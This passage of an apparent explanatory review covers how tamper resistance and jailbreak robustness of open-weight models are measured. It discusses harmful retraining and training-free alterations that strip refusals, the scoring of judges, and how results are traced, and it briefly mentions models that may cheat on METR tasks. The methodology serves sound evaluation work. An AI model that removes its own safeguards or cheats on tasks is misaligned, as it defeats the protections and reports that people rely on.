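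The 90% limit is also less precise than it appears, because Hossain and colleagues used only 140 MMLU-Pro questions to save computing time. For a model that starts at 45%, a fall of one tenth is 4.5 percentage points, or about six questions, while the margin of error on a single score is about eight points either way. Using the same questions before and after alteration reduces the noise, but some altered models probably passed or failed by luck.

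A general exam may also be the wrong measure for a particular kind of misuse. Hossain and colleagues checked whether other capabilities fell along with MMLU-Pro scores in 48 combinations of model and attack. Scores for instruction-following, mathematics and one of two coding tests usually fell too. Scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research, did not correlate with MMLU-Pro. A tester worried about biological weapons would do better to set the limit on a biology test.

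### How the attack budget changes the verdict

A defence can look strong or useless depending on how much effort the attacker is allowed. The defence Booster trains a model so that one step of harmful retraining does less to make it harmful. Hossain and colleagues tested it against LoRA retraining at two strengths. The weak attack allowed at most 64 training steps and used data that was 2% harmful. The strong one allowed up to 1,024 steps and used a larger share of harmful data.

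The researchers first found the best weak attack on the undefended model, then adjusted Booster's settings to resist it. They then searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the defended model. This second search is important because an attacker can adapt to a defence after its release.

| Model and attack | Result with Booster |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, weak attack | Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.07 |
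| Llama-3-8B base model, weak attack | Harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.41 |
| Every model tested, strong attack | Harmfulness was at least 0.82 |

Researchers who tested only the weak attack on Qwen3-8B could truthfully report that Booster removed almost all the harm. Outside researchers have used stronger attacks to overturn several published claims about defences.

Booster may still be worth using where someone can hold attackers to the weaker budget. A company that lets customers retrain a model on its servers can cap the number of steps and screen the data. Nobody can enforce these limits on a downloaded model, so the strong attack is the relevant test for open weights.

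The assessment of CRL also changed between versions of *TamperBench*. An earlier version called the method Triplet and described it as a leading defence, but in the current version CRL does no better than the undefended model against deliberate attacks. The jailbreak-tuning attacks previously used data that was 2% harmful and now use only harmful data. Other settings changed too, so the more harmful data may not fully explain the different result.

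Extra effort doesn't always help the attacker. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful training examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness score from about 0.63 to about 0.70, at similar capability. Letting the search choose among more training algorithms made no difference. A protocol should list each part of the budget separately, because a single total wouldn't show which part mattered.

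### Scoring the whole course of retraining

The worst-case score gives the end result but not how long the model held out. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested models repeatedly during retraining and combined the results into a "tamper resistance integral":

$$\text{TRI}=\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt$$

$T$ is the length of the attack, here 500 steps. $S(t)$ is safety after $t$ steps, measured as the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong. $C(t)$ is capability, measured as the model's average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, a model gets little credit for safety that comes from losing general capability. The published formula leaves out the division by $T$, but all the published scores are below 1, which implies that they were divided by $T$.

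For example, two models might both keep a capability of 0.6 while their safety scores drop from 0.7 to 0.3, one at step 400 and the other at step 50. A test at the end would not distinguish them, but the integral is 0.37 for the first and 0.20 for the second, which reflects the extra steps an attacker would need to lower the first model's safety score. In practice, Dahlgren and Muhamed estimated the integral from tests every 100 steps, so they could not have located the early drop exactly.

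Researchers ran four retraining attacks on 11 models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without a special defence, ranked first with a score of 0.358. TAR ranked last, whether its score was the 0.145 in their table or the 0.161 in their text. Its safety score, which rises with wrong answers, averaged 0.917. If each question has four options, a model that guesses gets 75% wrong. TAR did worse than guessing, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Its capability score averaged only 0.144.

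The differences near the top of the ranking are harder to interpret. The top defended Llama model scored 0.321 and an undefended one scored 0.316. Each test had only 100 questions, and changing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the defended model's lead. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that this model strikes the best balance among the defended ones, which seems fair, but their results do not show that it is better than an undefended model.

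The integral also rewards a high starting score. If retraining did not change a model that was never trained to withhold biology knowledge, that model would keep its original product of safety and capability for all 500 steps. It could outrank a model that resisted retraining well for a long time but was initially less capable. Attackers can also save a copy at any step and keep the best one, so an average over the whole run doesn't measure what they end up with. The integral is more useful as a measure of delay, alongside a worst-case score.

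### Alterations that need no training

Most tamper-resistant safeguards are designed to withstand retraining, but a user may be able to get around them without retraining the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM using known alterations that need few resources and no training. SEAM is meant to make harmful retraining wreck the model's general abilities. On one collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate against a Llama model rose from 0% to 96% with SEAM and from 4% to 62% with TAR. The model had kept its harmful knowledge, so an attacker only had to stop it from refusing, which never triggered SEAM's mechanism.

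The 96% from Kuo and colleagues is not comparable with a score from the worst-case formula above. They tried 96 versions of the alteration and counted a request as a success if any version worked on it, whereas the formula uses one altered model for all the requests. Choosing the best version separately for each request always gives an equal or higher score.

Kuo and colleagues also reported results for smaller budgets, which show how much the search contributed. A single version picked at random succeeded on 4% of requests, while one picked because it had worked well on a separate set of questions succeeded on 84%. Most of the 96% therefore reflects one effective alteration, but an attacker has to find it first. On another collection, the best single version chosen using the separate set succeeded on only 8%, while the best five together reached 90%, so a tester who tried only one would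 have badly underestimated the risk.

The paper's results for TAR are less certain because two of its tables give different success rates, 33% and 77%, for what it describes as the same full search on the second collection.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at ICML 2026, also reports large increases in harmful answers after models were altered without training. It covers three open-weight models, including one whose developers had built safety into its original training. The study recommends testing prompts, internal activations and weights before release. By that standard, the suite in *TamperBench* focuses heavily on retraining, which eight of its nine attacks require.

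### What pushes a worst-case score up or down

Most of these results come from small models. Hossain and colleagues ran limited checks on two larger ones, with 30 trials per attack. After harmful LoRA retraining, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their smaller relatives. Size alone evidently does not protect a model in this range. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 40 times as large as the Llama model, and the same budget may not have the same effect on it.

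The main reason for the gap is the amount of computing required. Forty trials for each of eight attacks on 21 models comes to 6,720 altered models, each of which needs its own training run and tests. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their own toolkit to remove the safeguards from the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a machine with eight high-end chips, so they wrote separate code and retrained a compressed copy. A tester who wants to compare models fairly must also search equally hard for a working attack on each one, even though an attacker needs only one altered version that works.

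A limited search may miss the most harmful settings, which makes the reported score too low. Noise has the opposite effect. If several settings are equally harmful, the one with the highest measured score is probably one that got lucky. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, gives the average size of this error for the larger of two independent estimates whose true values are equal:

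$$b \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{2\pi n}}$$

$\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the individual scores, and $n$ is the number of questions behind each estimate. With standard deviations of 0.4 and 100 questions, the larger estimate is too high by about 0.02 on average. With 40 equally harmful settings instead of two, the error would be nearly 0.09. The real error is probably smaller, because the trials share the same questions, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and because some settings really are more harmful than others.

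An error of this size could easily account for the difference between 0.87 with CRL and 0.88 without it, but it could not make a model that reliably refuses score above 0.74. A tester can reduce the bias by rerunning the winning attack on fresh questions and reporting that score, much as Kuo and colleagues did when they picked versions on a separate set. She should also remeasure capability, since the winner may have passed the capability limit by luck too.

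A search covers only the attacks in the suite, but Che and colleagues found some evidence that tampering tests also help with unknown prompt attacks. The better of two kinds of harmful retraining did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. AISI then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and retraining did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A model that withstands retraining therefore has a good chance of withstanding new prompts. However, all 65 models came from the same Llama model, and the results with SEAM suggest that resistance to retraining may not carry over to other kinds of tampering.

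When every attack in a suite fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the suite works on other models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Suppose a suite exposes the capability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely for a model without the capability as for one with it. If the suite exposes the capability in only half of the models that have it, the ratio falls to 1.9, and the failure is only weak evidence that the capability is absent.

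Undefended models can serve as this kind of control, and the attacks in *TamperBench* work on all of them. But they are an imperfect control for a defended model, because a defence may block the attacks in the suite but not other attacks that could recover the capability.

A mathematical guarantee of tamper resistance would avoid the need to try every attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that proving a model contains no information about a harmful subject does not guarantee that relearning it will be slow. The same input-output behaviour can come from different arrangements of the weights, and some arrangements learn much faster than others. They construct a model that contains no harmful information by two standard measures but recovers the harmful ability in a single training step. A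 guarantee would also have to limit how quickly an attacker's training can change the model.

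## Scoring answers and counting successes

Every attack success rate depends on a judge's decisions about which answers are harmful. Judges make mistakes, a test covers only a sample of the requests an attacker might send, and a model may answer the same request differently the next time. Any of these can change the result by more than the difference between two models.

### How well people agree

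Researchers check automated judges against human labels, but people also disagree about which answers are harmful. Two raters can agree often just by chance. If each marks a random 10% of answers as harmful, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

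Several recent studies found a kappa of about 0.8 between raters. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested closed models for the research organisation FAR.AI. Two people labelled a fifth of a 600-answer sample, with a kappa of 0.80. The two raters in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also reached 0.80, agreeing on 89% of 300 answers. In *ASPI* (2026), which tested whether AI agents follow instructions planted by an attacker, agreement among three raters was 0.78 on a similar measure.

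For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label the same 40 answers. The reviewers' reliability was 0.88 on whether an answer broke the rules, but only 0.54 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help. Either fault broke the rules, so reviewers could reach the same verdict for different reasons. One person then labelled the rest of the 859 answers used to check the automated judge.

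Researchers also define harm differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail or the answer was incomplete and full of caveats. Timm and colleagues counted only answers that gave specific, usable guidance, so their raters would have marked many of those answers as harmless.

### Rules and single model judges

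The simplest automated judge is a rule that searches answers for fixed phrases. Schwinn and colleagues note that early studies of language-model robustness often used this method. A typical rule looks for refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as a success. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text. But it counts nonsense and evasion as successes, and it misses harmful answers that begin with an apology. In *TRAP* (2026), a keyword rule was again more permissive than judges that graded answers against a written rubric.

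A language model can take an answer's content into account when scoring it, but the result depends heavily on which model is used. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four open-weight judges on the same 596 answers. Three people had already labelled each answer, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. Gao's figures imply a success rate of 53% with the classifier trained for this task, and 36%, 8% and 3% with the three small general-purpose chat models. Gao gave the chat models one short, untuned instruction, so better wording might have improved their results.

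Newer judges can disagree widely too. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judge models gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two open-weight models.

Many judges make most of their errors in one direction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the average success rate was 48% by the automated judge's labels and 30% by human labels. The judge marked 212 refusals as compliance and 10 compliant answers as refusals.

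Judges' published accuracy ranges from excellent to hardly better than guessing, partly because researchers test them on different kinds of answers. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, four judges had kappas between 0.74 and 0.94 against human labels. The researchers had first removed the 34 answers that their two raters could not settle, which were probably the hardest.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models, but only for answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. On a balanced set of the remaining answers, four judges averaged less than 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy would be higher on a complete test run, but success rates are calculated from flagged answers, and these judges could not reliably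 tell which of those were really harmful.

### When a panel helps

A panel of judges can correct individual mistakes if the judges make different ones. Suppose three judges each catch 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches 97% and wrongly flags 0.7%. The vote is no better than a single judge if they all make the same mistakes.

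*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used three models from different developers as judges: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the others' scores, and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. Four attacks succeeded in 15 conversations, and all three judges gave each of them a 4 or 5. The judges disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which did not affect the count.

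Owiredu-Ashley says the panel prevented errors in several other rounds, but the study has no human labels to show which judges were right. The three judge models were also the targets, so each graded some of its own answers. With only 15 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 27% success rate runs from about 11% to 52%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides direct evidence that model judges share mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one could be right as little as 17% of the time. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless people have checked the answers too. *ASPI* includes such a check. Its two model judges scored 0.94 for agreement with each other and 0.91 for agreement with people. Their task may also have been easier, since it is often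 clearer whether an agent followed a planted instruction than whether advice is harmful.

Timm and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three sets of instructions to rate whether each answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a success. This rule produced few false alarms but missed almost a quarter of the real successes.

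Those misses could affect the study's main result, a count of "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than 75% of requests in a subject area. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. If that rate applied throughout and each request had one answer, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count as universal.

The table compares these judges with human labels. Some of the percentages are calculated from the published counts.

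| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (Gao) | 97% | 16% |
| Three small chat models (Gao) | 65%, 17%, 6% | 13%, 1%, 1% |
| Single judge (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*) | 97% | 26% |
| One model, three checks (Timm and colleagues) | 76% | 2% |
| Group of models working in stages (Maple and colleagues) | 84% | 38% |

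The rows do not rank the judges, because each study used different answers and its own definition of harm.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can be right about most answers and still give a misleading success rate. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The judge is right about 94.5% of the answers, but the observed rate is 13.5%, more than a third above the true rate.

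If $\theta$ is the true rate, $c$ is the share of harmful answers caught, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers wrongly flagged, the observed rate $p$ is on average

$$p=c\,\theta+f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{c-f}=\frac{0.135-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.10$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests.

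Gao suggests a simpler correction, which multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In the example, precision is 90 out of 135, or 67%, so the corrected rate is 9%. This removes the false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. If half the answers were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, so a tester can't safely reuse a precision figure from another test.

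The correction removes bias, but the result is still uncertain. Suppose the tester sends Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, 200 different requests once each, and the judge flags 27 answers. The observed rate is 13.5%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 19%. Correcting both ends of that interval for the judge's mistakes gives about 5% to 16%, if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly.

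In practice she has to estimate them from answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled answers, the interval is about 2% to 17%. Nearly all of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of Heron's answers are harmless. If she can get more answers labelled, most of them should therefore be harmless ones.

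The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled answers as in the test. The MLCommons judge, for example, wrongly flagged 37.9% of the harmless labelled answers. At that rate, it should have flagged at least about 37.9% of any large set, even one with no harmful answers. But it flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks, and from that the formula gives an impossible −42% as the share of harmful answers. The judge's error rate must have been lower in the main test than on the labelled answers, probably because the main test contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

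Maple and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as precise. They grade each model by the ratio of its rate to a reference model's, and they expect this ratio to absorb part of the judge's error. But false alarms also distort ratios. With the judge from the worked example, true rates of 5% and 20% become observed rates of 9.25% and 22%, so a ratio of 4 shrinks to 2.4. On the MLCommons scale, that would raise the worse model's grade from "Poor" to "Fair".

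A judge's errors are more serious when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the judge's labels put the rates at 46% and 60%. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, and the second model's figures are 90% and 30%. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

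Lee and colleagues argue that testers can reuse a judge's error rates on a new set of answers if its mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly good or bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this condition can fail when the answers come from different models. Fiedler measured judge quality as $c-f$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's.

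The formula divides by this number, so a small error in it can greatly change the result. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. These judges graded correctness rather than harm, but the calculation is the same. A tester comparing two models should have people label a sample of answers from each.

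### Counting repeated tries

If each try has probability $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A request with a 5% chance of success per try has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The same conversion works for a whole test only if every request has the same chance. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 5% per try, but only about 33% of requests succeed within ten tries, because the first half succeed about 65% of the time and the second half never do. A tester therefore needs to know how success varies between requests to convert a single-try average into a ten-try rate. She can calculate both rates if she saves the verdict on every answer.

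False alarms build up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 40% of requests within ten tries. The real effect may be smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its verdict on similar answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tests an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered tries per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Having a person check the flagged answers would address false alarms more directly.

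### Why the same weights give different answers

Two testers with identical model files can get different answers. The most obvious cause is random sampling. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes the sampling repeatable on the same setup.

Differences can remain even if the software always picks the most likely token, because computers round numbers as they calculate. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The effect is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the software picks, and therefore the text that every later token depends on.

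Batching, or processing several prompts together, can also change the order of the calculations. But *AdversariaLLM* reports mismatches in batches of unequal prompts that were much larger than rounding alone would explain.

The test checked for exact text matches, which overstates the effect on a success rate, because two differently worded refusals both count as refusals.

Compression changes a model's weights, so a compressed copy is technically a different model. Compression can affect the judge's verdicts as well as the target's answers. When Gao compressed the trained classifier to 4 bits, its verdicts matched the stored ones on 98.7% of the 596 answers, so about eight changed. Testers should therefore record the exact version of both the judge and the target.

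Running the whole test several times shows how much these effects matter, but it does not replace a confidence interval. If a model always gives harmful answers to the same 27 of the 200 requests and never to the others, every run will give exactly 13.5%, but another 200 requests from the same source could give 10% or 18%.

### Which rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates compare different quantities. For example, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for an attack that varies the decoding settings, and 31% for a gradient attack on the same model. The first figure used the best of 392 answers to each request, while the second used a single answer. With 392 tries, even a request with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

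Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each request 50 times without a jailbreak, at a high temperature. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had earlier found that the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries. The five-point difference means little because the two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

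The requests can also measure the wrong thing. Chu and colleagues' collection had ten requests about political activities that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly did. A model that answered the other nine would get a worse safety score for behaviour that its developer may have allowed. Schwinn and colleagues raise a similar objection to benchmarks that count copyright violations as safety failures, since some developers never trained their models to avoid such violations.

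Testing every model with the same requests, number of tries and judge solves part of the problem. *AdversariaLLM* also introduces JudgeZoo, a package with standard versions of 13 judges from earlier papers, which warns users if their settings differ from the original ones. But a judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another, and some of the requests may be badly chosen.

Shared benchmarks also change over time. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from text models by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that the smaller increase does not show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

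A tester can rank two models by their success rates if the tester used the same requests and attack budget for both, counted tries the same way, and checked the judge's errors on answers from both models. The difference between the rates must also be larger than the remaining uncertainty. A single-try rate is not comparable with a best-of-ten rate, nor is a score from a keyword rule comparable with one from a strict rubric, however many requests each test used.

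Without separate judge error rates for each model, only large differences are reasonably safe to interpret, such as the 62-point gap between Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-120b in Fang and colleagues' common runs. Judge errors alone could produce a gap that large only if the judge treated the two models' answers very differently, but ordinary errors could easily produce a gap of five points.

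## Tracing a published number back to its raw records

Researchers compute a published attack success rate from records of a model's answers and a judge's scores for them. The rate's lineage is the recorded chain of inputs and steps from those records to the number. If the lineage is complete, an outsider can recompute the rate without running the model again. If someone finds a mistake in one of the inputs or steps, they can use the lineage to find which other numbers the mistake affects.

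### The chain as a graph

A lineage forms a graph. The nodes are files, such as the model's weights, the test questions, the transcripts of the answers, the judge's verdicts and the tables that summarise them. The edges are steps, each one a particular version of a program that reads some files and writes another. For the 31% success rate of Heron, the imaginary open-weight model from earlier, the main line is

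$$\text{weights, requests}\xrightarrow{\ \text{attack}\ }\text{answers}\xrightarrow{\ \text{judge}\ }\text{verdicts}\xrightarrow{\ \text{count}\ }31\%$$

The tester should keep a short record with every file, listing its checksum, the version and settings of the program that made it, who ran the step and when, and anything left out.

Checksums matter because two records can share an identifier but have different contents. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Every Eval Ever*, which describes a shared format and public database for evaluation results. They reran tests from HELM, a Stanford evaluation framework, and compared their records with the official ones. For one test, both sets of records had the same 1,000 question identifiers, but none of the questions matched. HELM had drawn the questions at random from a table and numbered them by position. A newer version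 of pandas, a common data library, ordered the table's rows differently, so the same code with the same random seed drew different questions. A researcher who matched the two sets by identifier would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

The list of exclusions matters for Heron because ten requests got no readable verdict, and a reader needs to know which ten and whether the tester counted them. If a setting is unknown, the tester should leave it blank, because a reader can't tell a guessed default from a recorded value.

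### Changing the judge

If the judge's developer releases a new version and Heron's tester switches to it, she has to recompute everything that depends on the judge's verdicts but can keep everything else.

| File or number | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 200 requests and 1,000 answers | On file | Unchanged |
| Average length of an answer | 240 words | Unchanged |
| Human labels on a sample of the answers | On file | Unchanged |
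| Answers marked harmful | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) |
| Requests with at least one harmful answer | 62 of 200 (31%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |
| The same, without requests that got no readable verdict | 62 of 190 (33%) | 55 of 194 (28%) |
| Requests that succeed without the jailbreak | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |

She kept Heron's answers, so she doesn't have to run it again. But she does have to rejudge the answers she collected without the jailbreak. Otherwise, part of the difference between the new success rate and the baseline will come from the change of judge. The human labels are still valid, but she needs to recompute the judge's error rates and any success rate she corrected using those rates.

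A ranking of Heron against another model is also out of date until someone rejudges the other model's answers. If that model's tester saved only a percentage, there are no saved answers to rejudge, and the comparison requires a new run.

The answers remain valid only because this attack always makes five attempts. If it stopped at the first attempt the judge marked as successful, the answers would also depend on the judge, and the tester would have to attack Heron again. The graph would show this dependency, as an edge from the judge to the answers, only if she had recorded the judge as an input to the attack.

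### Inspect's logs

Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI, records most of this chain for a single run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for each task with the model, the settings, the time, every question and answer, the scores and the totals. If a run breaks off, the tester can retry it, and Inspect reuses the answers it already has and writes a new log without changing the old one. A second tester can export the settings from a log and use them to start the same run.

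By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that fail. To check exactly what a model received on every call, a tester has to turn on full logging before the run.

Inspect also lets a reviewer change a score if she decides that the judge misread an answer, and she can record her name and reason. Inspect keeps the original score and every later edit, and it recomputes the totals unless she tells it not to. If she saves the result over the old file, though, the file's checksum changes, and a reader who noted the old checksum can no longer find the version behind the published number. It is safer to save the edited log as a new file and publish both.

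Reviewers should be careful with logs from strangers. Inspect can read a log and recompute its totals without running any code that the log names, but retrying or rescoring does run such code. UK AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. This also makes the log weaker evidence, since a dishonest tester could rewrite the edit history along with the scores. A checksum published at the time of the run would expose later changes, but not a log that was false from the start.

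### A shared database of results

Most published results appear in different formats across papers, leaderboards and blog posts, not as Inspect logs. Batzner and colleagues built Every Eval Ever to put these results into one format. By May 2026 its database held more than 200,000 results from about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks.

Each record shows who ran the evaluation, whether they built the model, which framework and version they used, and how to read the score. It has separate fields for when the evaluation ran and when the record was created. A contributor can attach a second file with the individual questions and answers, and the main record then includes that file's checksum and row count. Contributors leave out unknown settings, and the format doesn't fill in defaults.

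The database keeps conflicting results as separate records. For example, testers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, because they used different evaluation frameworks. Each record includes the framework's name, so a reader can see the likely reason for the difference.

Two numbers can also differ because of the last step in the chain. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues report values of 5.47 and 8.79 for Llama-2-7B on the same text. The model's total error was identical, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words. A reader who saw only the word "perplexity" might think the higher value came from a damaged model.

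Batzner and colleagues also propose rules for corrections. Nobody may change a record once the database has accepted it. A contributor who finds a small mistake adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If the data were faulty, the maintainers mark the record as retracted and give a reason, but they don't delete it. Researchers who used the old number can still find it and see what replaced it. When Batzner and colleagues wrote, there had been no disputes in which to test these rules.

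### From a score to its evidence

Evaluation Cards is a website and reporting format that takes its results from Every Eval Ever and adds information about the models and benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a path with five levels for every score: a family of benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the metric. For example, one claim is that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The site lists this score as accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, a benchmark in the MATH family, as reported through Artificial Analysis. Another "MATH" score might come from different questions, so the path helps readers avoid comparing the two.

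Contributors label each score on the site as coming from the model's developer or from an outside party. The site flags missing settings and cases where two parties report different scores, but it gives no grades.

Readers often can't trace a published number all the way to its raw records. About 71% of the results in Every Eval Ever came through alphaXiv, a website for research papers. Numbers copied from papers usually come without the model answers used to calculate them, so a reader can find the paper but can't recompute the number.

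### How much is missing, and how often reporters disagree

Reuel and colleagues grouped about 102,000 results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The maximum answer length was missing in 95.6% and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests of AI agents, nobody had recorded the plan the agent followed or the limits on its run.

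Even the remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable, because the list of required settings leaves out the random seed and the hardware. Some of the gaps, though, may come from how contributors collected the results, since somebody who copies only the scores can easily miss a setting that a paper mentions in an appendix.

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party reported results. The outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers filled in none.

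Batzner and colleagues found similar gaps. More than 98% of the results in their database don't name the service that ran the model. That figure overstates the problem a little, because models run on the tester's own machine have no such service, and the format uses a different field for those runs. The two analyses share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Disagreements are hard to find because few results have a second source. Of the model and benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had scores from only one party. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues used that threshold for every benchmark, whatever its size, so chance probably explains some of the gaps. The share falls to 7.2% among all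 pairs with more than one reporting party, probably because many of those parties used different metrics.

Outside reporting is more common for safety benchmarks than for agent benchmarks. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of safety results, compared with 15.1% of agent results.

### A corrected number: METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes one of the best-known derived values in AI, which it had to correct in March 2026. The value measures what models can do, not how well they resist attacks, but it is calculated from raw records through a similar series of steps.

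METR's "time horizon" describes the length of task that a model can complete. A horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, the calculation starts with about 1,000 runs per model, several on each task. Programs and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and reviewers decide whether to change those scores. METR then has one table of successes and failures and another of how long each task takes a person.

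The next step fits a curve to the two tables. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of success is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program looks for the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the results. It gives each task less weight if the suite has many similar ones.

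The mistake was in this step. As METR (2026) explained in a note by its researcher Alexander Barry, the program had been maximising

$$C\sum_t w_t\big[S_t\log p(t)+(1-S_t)\log(1-p(t))\big]-\beta^2$$

where $S_t$ is the model's success rate on a task and $w_t$ is the task's weight. The sum measures how well the curve fits the results. The last term is a penalty on steep curves. With $C$ set to 10, the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow.

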